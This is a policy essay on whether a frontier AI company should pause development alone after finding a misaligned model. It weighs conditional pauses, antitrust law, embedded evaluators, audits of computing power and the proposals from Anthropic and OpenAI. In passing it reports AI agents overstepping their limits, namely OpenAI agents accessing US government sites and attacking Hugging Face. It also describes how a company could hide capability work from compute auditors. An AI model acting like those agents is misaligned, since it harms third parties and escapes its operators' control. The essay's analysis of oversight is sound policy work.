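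A company that pauses alone can also decide what the pause covers. It can stop particular teams and projects without first agreeing with its competitors on where capability research ends and safety research begins. Irving suggests that the company offer to adapt its definition later so that others could join.

Irving disagrees that a company would more readily promise to pause if its rivals do than agree to pause alone, even though the conditional promise would not require it to stop while they race. A company can stop its own training by giving an order, but a conditional promise obliges it to judge what its rivals are doing and act on that judgment. Its executives would have to explain to investors that they had halted the main product because of an inference about another company's data centre.

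Conditional promises can also fail without anyone breaking them. If each of two companies promises to pause once the other has, both can keep racing forever. One of them has to pause first, or an outsider has to set a date for both. Irving's version solves this by having one company pause first for a limited time. That company makes the difficult judgement about its rival at the end of the pause, when it decides whether to resume. By then it has at least shown that it was willing to stop.

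### Whether it is wrong to keep building

Mowshowitz writes that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, you should stop unless you have a very good reason to continue. He thinks the argument should begin with this principle rather than with strategy. The principle puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to keep going. It also makes a competitor's recklessness a poor excuse, just as most people wouldn't accept "someone else would have done it" from a person who had endangered a stranger.

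*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length several analogies Alexander used to answer this kind of objection. Alexander thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but doesn't think one country should disarm while its enemies stay armed. On this view, failing to reach a deal doesn't oblige the better side to give in.

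Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to do it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had broken up the cartels' plot should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The right comparison depends on what the careful company's model would do. A Ukrainian soldier who fights reduces the harm an invader can do and doesn't risk destroying Ukraine. But a company that trains a misaligned model past the danger threshold adds a danger of the same kind as its rivals'. Alexander's analogies therefore work badly for a company that has just found a serious fault in its own model and is considering a pause to fix it, though they work better for one whose models are reliable enough to defend people against other AI.

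The same dispute applies to individual employees. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks people who quit while raising the alarm clearly have an effect. But if the employees most likely to support a pause leave first, the company may become less willing to pause, whereas a company that pauses as Irving suggests keeps them and gives them more to do.

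*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers, rather than companies, pledge to pause their work on stated conditions. If the pledge took effect only once enough researchers at every leading company had signed, no single company would lose its most careful people while the others kept theirs. The organisers would still have to persuade people to risk their jobs, and they might never reach a threshold high enough to matter.

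### Whether companies spend a lead on safety

Alexander's fallback is for the careful companies to widen their lead now and pause together only when AI is about to become dangerous. Vitalik considers this little different from any other race. He objects by citing an older essay in which Alexander praised "asymmetric" weapons, such as logical debate, that work better for people who are right. Building a lead works equally well for anyone with enough chips, including a company that wrongly believes it is virtuous.

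Alexander replied that he also favours win-win bargaining, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on their pause. If they did fail, racing would be the only part of his plan left.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) gives the best economic reason for wanting a lead. Companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely during training and delaying when something looks dangerous. Both are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

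But a company that is able to prioritize safety won't necessarily do so. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes progress in making AI safe from "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. A lead makes restraint easier, but the company still has to recognize when it needs to stop, and then do so.

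A developer always has a reason to wait a little longer before pausing, because alignment research is more useful on models that closely resemble the dangerous ones. If a month of lead is three times as useful just before the danger threshold as it is now, the developer should save it only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of using it then. Suppose it has a 50% chance of still having the lead, a 70% chance of recognising the moment, and a 70% chance of stopping once it does. The combined chance is about 25%, so it should use the month now. If it had an 80% chance of keeping the lead, the combined chance would be 39% and it should wait.

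The first of those probabilities looks low, given how quickly OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in November. According to CA23, Anthropic's plan is to finish an intelligence explosion after the pause and gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step to prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. If so, Anthropic would use its lead for a short burst of safety research before the riskiest part of the plan.

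The third probability may be higher than critics assume, because companies do sometimes slow down for safety at some commercial risk. OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic put off a pretraining run, when neither had a clear lead. But these delays lasted only weeks, and a company about to build the most powerful technology in the world would have far more reason to talk itself out of stopping.

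### Whether a pause persuades anyone

Supporters of pausing alone need the pause to change someone else's behaviour, because the company's own lead gives it so little time. They got some encouragement in September, when the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call for the industry to pace itself within about a day of his making it (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. The US and Chinese governments did not take up the idea.

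Agreeing with an essay takes little sacrifice, though, and none of those companies is known to have stopped training because of it. A long pause would be much stronger evidence that a company is sincere. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company sincerely believes its technology could be catastrophic. If 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would publish a worried essay, reading the essay should raise the observer's estimate only to 39%. If half of sincere companies but only 2% of insincere ones would stop for six months, seeing such a pause should raise the estimate from 30% to 91%.

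A two-week pause would change the estimate much less, because a company might accept one that short for the publicity. Even a rival convinced of the company's sincerity could decide that its own models are safer.

A commenter on the earlier essay *AI pause will likely backfire* raised the more basic objection that a lone company's halt "is not credible without assurances" and probably does little about the wider race. This objection is now easier to answer because independent evaluators inside the company could supply those assurances, although they can't make a rival want to join the pause.

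Governments have been harder to persuade. On 29 September, after two pauses at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the commitment as recommending internal controls and leaving audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The signing came just after OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed US government websites. If that incident didn't produce binding rules, a company shouldn't count on its pause producing them within three months. However, a government that has already decided to regulate might find a pause useful as evidence that the companies could comply.

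### Whether the frontier is worse without the careful company

Decker argues that if the leading companies stopped, trailing companies would catch up and the field would end up with riskier strategies. This argument depends on how much a careful company restrains the others, and a rough calculation shows that it would take little for a pause to backfire.

In the earlier example, five companies each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, for a total of 9.6%. If one of them pauses for the whole year, the total falls unless its absence raises the risk from each of the other four to about 2.5%. If the pausing company's own risk was only 0.5%, a rise from 2% to about 2.1% in each of the others would cancel the benefit, so a safer company has a weaker case for pausing alone.

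There is some reason to think Anthropic restrains its rivals. CA23, though critical of the company's strategy, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, that its commercial success helps it influence policy, and that its models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. A long absence could put all of this at risk. But a company that paused for three months, kept selling its products and published its alignment work would lose very little influence, and might gain some. Rivals might also take more care with one fewer competitor to beat, as in the first of the three-team examples.

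Decker also objects to pausing now because he sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years, and thinks a pause today would waste the careful companies' lead. Amodei fears a catastrophic botnet much sooner, within six to twelve months, although that would be a lesser disaster than extinction. Even if Decker is right about the three years, his conclusion doesn't quite follow. Companies gain and lose leads of a few months within weeks, so a lead lost in 2026 would probably not decide who was ahead in 2029. A pause this early would delay the danger very little, but it would also do little lasting damage to the company's position.

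### A three-month pause with a condition

Take a company that finds a serious misalignment and expects to need three months to repair it. It has 174 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its nearest American rival has 172, and the illustrative danger threshold is again 188. Everyone gains 14 points a year when they aren't paused. The company announces these terms:

1. It stops all frontier training and capability research, keeps selling its existing models, and moves the researchers to the repair.
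2. After one month, outside evaluators report whether the rival has stopped its own frontier training.
3. If the rival has stopped, both stay paused until the end of the third month.
4. If it hasn't, the company resumes training other models, but keeps the misaligned one shut down until it passes tests chosen in advance.

| What happens | Company reaches 188 | Rival reaches 188 | Delay to the frontier |
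|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | Month 12 | Month 13.7 | None |
| Rival joins after one month | Month 15 | Month 15.7 | 3 months |
| Rival refuses; company resumes after one month | Month 13 | Month 13.7 | 1 month |
| Rival refuses; company stays paused for all three | Month 15 | Month 13.7 | 1.7 months |

A Chinese developer makes no difference here. Abu Baker (2026) argued in November, in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, that American companies could slow down for a month without losing their lead to China, and a reply put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 162 points. A developer starting from that score would gain 3.5 points during the pause and reach 188 in month 22.

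The condition protects the company's position more than it slows the frontier. If the rival has a 30% chance of joining either way, the conditional pause delays the frontier by 1.6 months on average, and an unconditional three-month pause delays it by 2.1. The conditional pause delays the frontier longer only if the condition makes the rival more likely to join. It might well do so, because a rival gains more from continuing if the company will stay paused regardless. If the rival has only a 10% chance of joining an unconditional pause, the conditional pause causes a longer delay once the rival's chance of joining it exceeds about 42%.

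The evaluators' report could be wrong. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of having stopped, and the evaluators correctly identify 80% of real pauses and 90% of continued training. When they report that the rival has stopped, there is still a 23% chance that it hasn't. In that case, the company would stay paused for two more months and fall behind. A single check after a month is weak protection. Keeping evaluators at the rival throughout would be better, if the rival allowed it.

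The fourth term separates deciding whether to keep waiting for a rival from deciding whether the model is safe. A rival's refusal is a good reason to stop waiting, but it is no evidence that the model is safe, and passing the tests can't prove that either. Decker argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause that waits for certainty would never end. The company can avoid this by naming the tests before it pauses and accepting that passing them means the fault is fixed well enough to continue.

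A developer that pauses also needs to be able to restart. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would break the momentum of investment and cause an AI winter, a long period of little funding or progress. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that society would stop AI and then fail to resume for a very long time, because people don't forget about something so valuable. Both are writing about AI as a whole. If only one company paused, investors would keep funding the field but could move some of their money to the rival. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* lists investor confidence among the things a company risks by slowing down alone. A published date for the check gives investors some reason to wait.

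The decision is hardest when the rival refuses to pause and the company's other models may share the fault because they were trained in much the same way. Resuming after one month would put the company slightly ahead of its rival at the danger threshold, rather than 1.3 months behind if it stayed paused. But the frontier would reach that threshold three weeks sooner, and the company would spend two months developing models with an unfinished repair. If those models carry an 8% annual risk of catastrophe, the two months add about a 1.4% chance of catastrophe, and it is hard to see how a three-week lead could make up for that. At 2% a year, they add about 0.3%, and a company with good reason to think itself much safer than its rival could defend resuming.

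## What would slow all developers at once

A company that pauses alone has to guess whether its rivals will too. A standing arrangement could settle that beforehand, but it would need a trigger that applies to every developer near the frontier, a way to check that they have all stopped, and a penalty for any that haven't. As of early December 2026, no arrangement has all three.

A joint pause could delay the frontier much longer than a pause by one company. In the earlier example, the company is at 174 points and its rival at 172. This version adds a Chinese developer at 162. If the company pauses alone for nine months, the frontier reaches 188 points only 1.7 months later than it would have without the pause. If the rival pauses too, the delay is the full nine months, because the company reaches 188 first, in month 21, and the Chinese developer gets there in month 22.3.

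### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which turns one developer's failed test into a stop for everyone. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
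3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, the developer that looks hardest for faults no longer falls behind those that don't look, so it has less reason to avoid a difficult test.

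However, the trigger is poorly suited to misalignment, because the tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for its behaviour. A scheme meant to give developers time for repairs would also need alignment tests, which are harder to standardise. A rival could argue that its own model was not "similar" enough to require a pause, just as it could dismiss a warning today. A fix would also count as related research, so a strict ban on publishing would keep it from the developers who need it.

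### The antitrust problem

If AI companies agreed to stop development together, they might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without considering the benefits. A promise by several companies to stop developing their products looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

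The risk depends on how the companies come to stop. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assessed each:

| Version | Why the other developers stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They signed a contract with each other | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each promised a shared auditor to stop if anyone's model failed | Uncertain, though a court might agree to weigh the benefits |
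| Legal requirement | A law or regulation obliges them to | None |

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a case in which engineers argued that competing on price would make their work unsafe. The US Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of antitrust law. An AI company that told a court that competition was making its models unsafe would be making a similar argument.

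Felstead expects most other safety work between rivals to survive a legal challenge. Sharing incident reports is probably fine, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too, so companies can't rely entirely on a sympathetic federal administration, and the fear of a lawsuit may be enough to deter them from cooperating.

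Congress could remove much of the fear of antitrust liability. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects many joint research ventures, to cover safety pauses agreed through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an AI equivalent of the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. This would clearly let OpenAI warn Anthropic about a fault, but it is less clear whether it would let them agree to pause development.

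In September, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that rivals could at least discuss safety. Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei’s call to slow down* that Europe has no equivalent. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A waiver from Washington might therefore leave companies exposed in Europe, where they all sell.

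Irving's conditional pause has a legal advantage here because a company that decides on its own to stop has made no agreement with anyone. The advantage shrinks if the company then negotiates with its rival over how long both will pause. The safest way to stop several companies at once is to pass a law requiring them to stop.

### Checking that everyone has slowed

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asks for the means to slow AI development but does not ask for a slowdown. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that companies should start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

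One such tool, embedded evaluators, has since come into limited use. These are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Amodei wants them to check that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. According to Constantin, Anthropic offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. They had started work there by the end of November. OpenAI has promised to bring in embedded evaluators too.

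An evaluator with that access could probably tell whether a company had stopped a large training run, which is what a rival considering a matching pause most needs to know. But evaluators can check only promises that companies have made, and so far few of those concern speed. Evaluators also need the company's permission to be there, so a company that wanted to break a promise could ask them to leave, though that would itself be a fairly clear warning.

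Audits of computing power would give a more precise answer. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, the type of chip, how long it ran and which model it used. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more computation per hour. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

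A company could still cheat. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the company's computing power is idle because some chips are spares, broken or not yet in service. If a company limited to 15% for capabilities research secretly used all of this idle capacity too, it would have 22%, nearly 50% more than allowed. By the formula Tadepalli used, its software progress would be about 19% faster if the extra chips went only to experiments, and up to 47% faster if AI agents did all the research. This would be a serious breach for an auditor to miss, but the cap would still slow the company a great deal compared with when it used 64%.

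Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. An auditor can check a log against the machines in a known data centre, but needs other evidence, such as power records or a whistleblower's report, to find a secret one.

### What a penalty has to do

Detection deters a company only if it leads to a penalty. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company gained 1 by racing instead of pausing if its rival paused, and 2 if its rival raced. The expected penalty for racing has to exceed 2 for pausing to be the better choice in both cases. If auditors catch 90% of violations, the penalty has to be above about 2.2. If they catch only 60%, it has to be above about 3.3, so better audits reduce the penalty needed to deter racing.

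A fine may be too small to deter a company that could gain the lead in the world's most valuable technology. Blocking the model it trained in breach of the rules would be more effective, because that takes away what the company gained. Only a government can do that to an unwilling company.

Lawsuits after the fact are a poor substitute for regulation. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone isn't enough because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. A catastrophe could easily do more damage than any company could pay for, and a company that expects to go bankrupt either way has little reason to care how much it would owe.

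### The proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law got in the way. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that proved possible. In November, he turned the parts that concern American companies into five principles for legislation:

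1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
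5. Companies can't train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. States could pass stricter rules in most areas. Together, the proposed rules come closer than any other company's proposal to what a shared slowdown needs. The first rule would make it harder to keep a warning private, and the power to block a model is a real penalty.

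Deciding when to use that power is difficult. Lifland supports giving it to the government, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work, but expects decisions to be contested because the science of assessing risk is immature. Officials will often fail if they have to prove that a model is unsafe before they can stop it. Requiring companies to prove safety instead may force every developer to stop, which Amodei says he doesn't want.

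OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would instead limit how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

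To compare models, OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that came next. A model that gave each of them a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave them 50% would have a perplexity of 2, so a lower perplexity means a better model.

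Perplexity is easy to measure and, unlike a benchmark, has no pass mark for models to cluster around. But it mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can turn the same model into a far more capable agent without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and the worst misbehaviour of 2026 came from agents trained this way. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous. Developers would also all need to use the same test text, which none of them could have trained on.

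OpenAI has suggested a better first threshold, which would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A developer that can't tell what its model is doing also can't tell whether a repair has worked, so this limit would apply when repairs were likely to take longest. OpenAI has not proposed a number, an inspector or a penalty. It had earlier called for an international body able to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, but it has not settled who would hold that power.

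### What is already in force

California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and their test results, as Amodei noted in June. Rivals and the public learn more about each company from these disclosures, but the laws don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a meeting on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as attending. The list does not include Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or any Chinese developer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

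Amodei believes the accord supports something like his embedded evaluators. Görgen read it more harshly, as leaving audits to the companies' own boards. Both could be right, because an outside evaluator may still report to the board of the company being evaluated. That would help a careful board, but rivals wouldn't learn from it whether the company had stopped training. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Companies would then be legally required to develop AI with better controls, but they could still do so at any speed unless the White House also added a limit on pace.

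The US also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in a footnote to his November essay, citing a White House fact sheet on the Chinese state visit. A hotline could warn developers who might otherwise hear of an incident late or distrust the source, but it would not oblige anyone to stop. Its speed would also depend on the companies that supply the information, and OpenAI needed nine days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

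| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York disclosure laws | In force | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary; working at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | None, but they could check one |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None reported |
| US–China incident hotline | The White House has taken steps to set it up | None |
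| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Voluntary, as an experiment | A small one, at one company |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed | For companies near the frontier, if Congress passes them |
| OpenAI's capability ceiling | Proposed | For every developer that agrees |
| Audited computing power with a 15% cap | Proposed | For every company under the cap |
| Coordinated pausing | Proposed | After a failed test |

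Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is the only measure that already slows a developer. Parekh notes that safety and security researchers can still use a new model during that time, and Amodei said the period could grow, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported. It is currently about a fifth as long as the period he wants the law to require, and no competitor has to adopt it.

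### Whether China has to agree

Even if Congress passed all five of Amodei's principles, Chinese developers could still carry on. People who agree that AI should slow down disagree about how much this matters.

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He wants tight controls on chip exports, which would give American companies more room to slow down without falling behind. He rejects a halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants to coordinate with China, but Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, which Amodei never says outright.

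Lifland, who expects safety to take many years, thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. The running example gives a sense of how far apart these positions are. Without a pause, the leading American company reaches 188 in month 12. However long the American companies slow down together, the delay to the frontier ends when the Chinese developer arrives:

| Chinese developer's pace, in points a year | Chinese developer reaches 188 | Longest delay without China |
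|---|---|---|
| 14 | Month 22.3 | 10 months |
| 10 | Month 31.2 | 19 months |
| 7 | Month 44.6 | 33 months |
| 4.3 | Month 72.6 | About 5 years |

Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". He could get that without Beijing's cooperation if chip controls and having no American models to copy kept the Chinese developer to somewhere between 9 and 13 points a year, which is plausible given the delays at Moonshot and Z.AI. To gain five years, the developer's pace would have to fall by more than two-thirds and stay there. Controls strict enough to do that would be hard to maintain, and one successful theft of an American model could undo their effect.

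So the two sides differ mainly over how long alignment will take. Amodei's plan would leave enough time to fix a fault that people can observe and test, but finding a dependable way to align AI much more capable than people would fit in that time only if the research went unusually well.

The AI Futures Project would therefore approach China first and fall back on something like Amodei's plan if that failed. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever it was offered, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. Irving's conditional pause works the same way, but applies to companies rather than countries.

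A country can try this with less risk of losing its lead than a company can. If American developers stopped for six months of talks, the Chinese developer in the example would rise from 162 to 169, still five points behind the leader. If the talks failed, the United States would still be ahead, but with less than half its lead left for any later repair. A company that paused alone for the same six months would fall behind a domestic rival.

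Negotiators would then have to agree on something they could verify. China is unlikely to let American evaluators into its laboratories, or to accept limits while the United States tightens chip controls. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends borrowing from arms control, where inspectors have long worked between governments that distrust each other. It also recommends giving a UN-backed international body the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would cover developers that Amodei's law does not. But arms-control treaties tend to take years to negotiate, and the American lead in the example would be gone in ten months.

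A badly designed agreement could also be worse than none, as Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, argued when he signed the employees' statement. He insisted that pacing would work "only if it is done internationally". If a treaty stopped the developers that inspectors could see but missed a secret project, the world's most capable model might end up with the people least willing to let anyone examine it.
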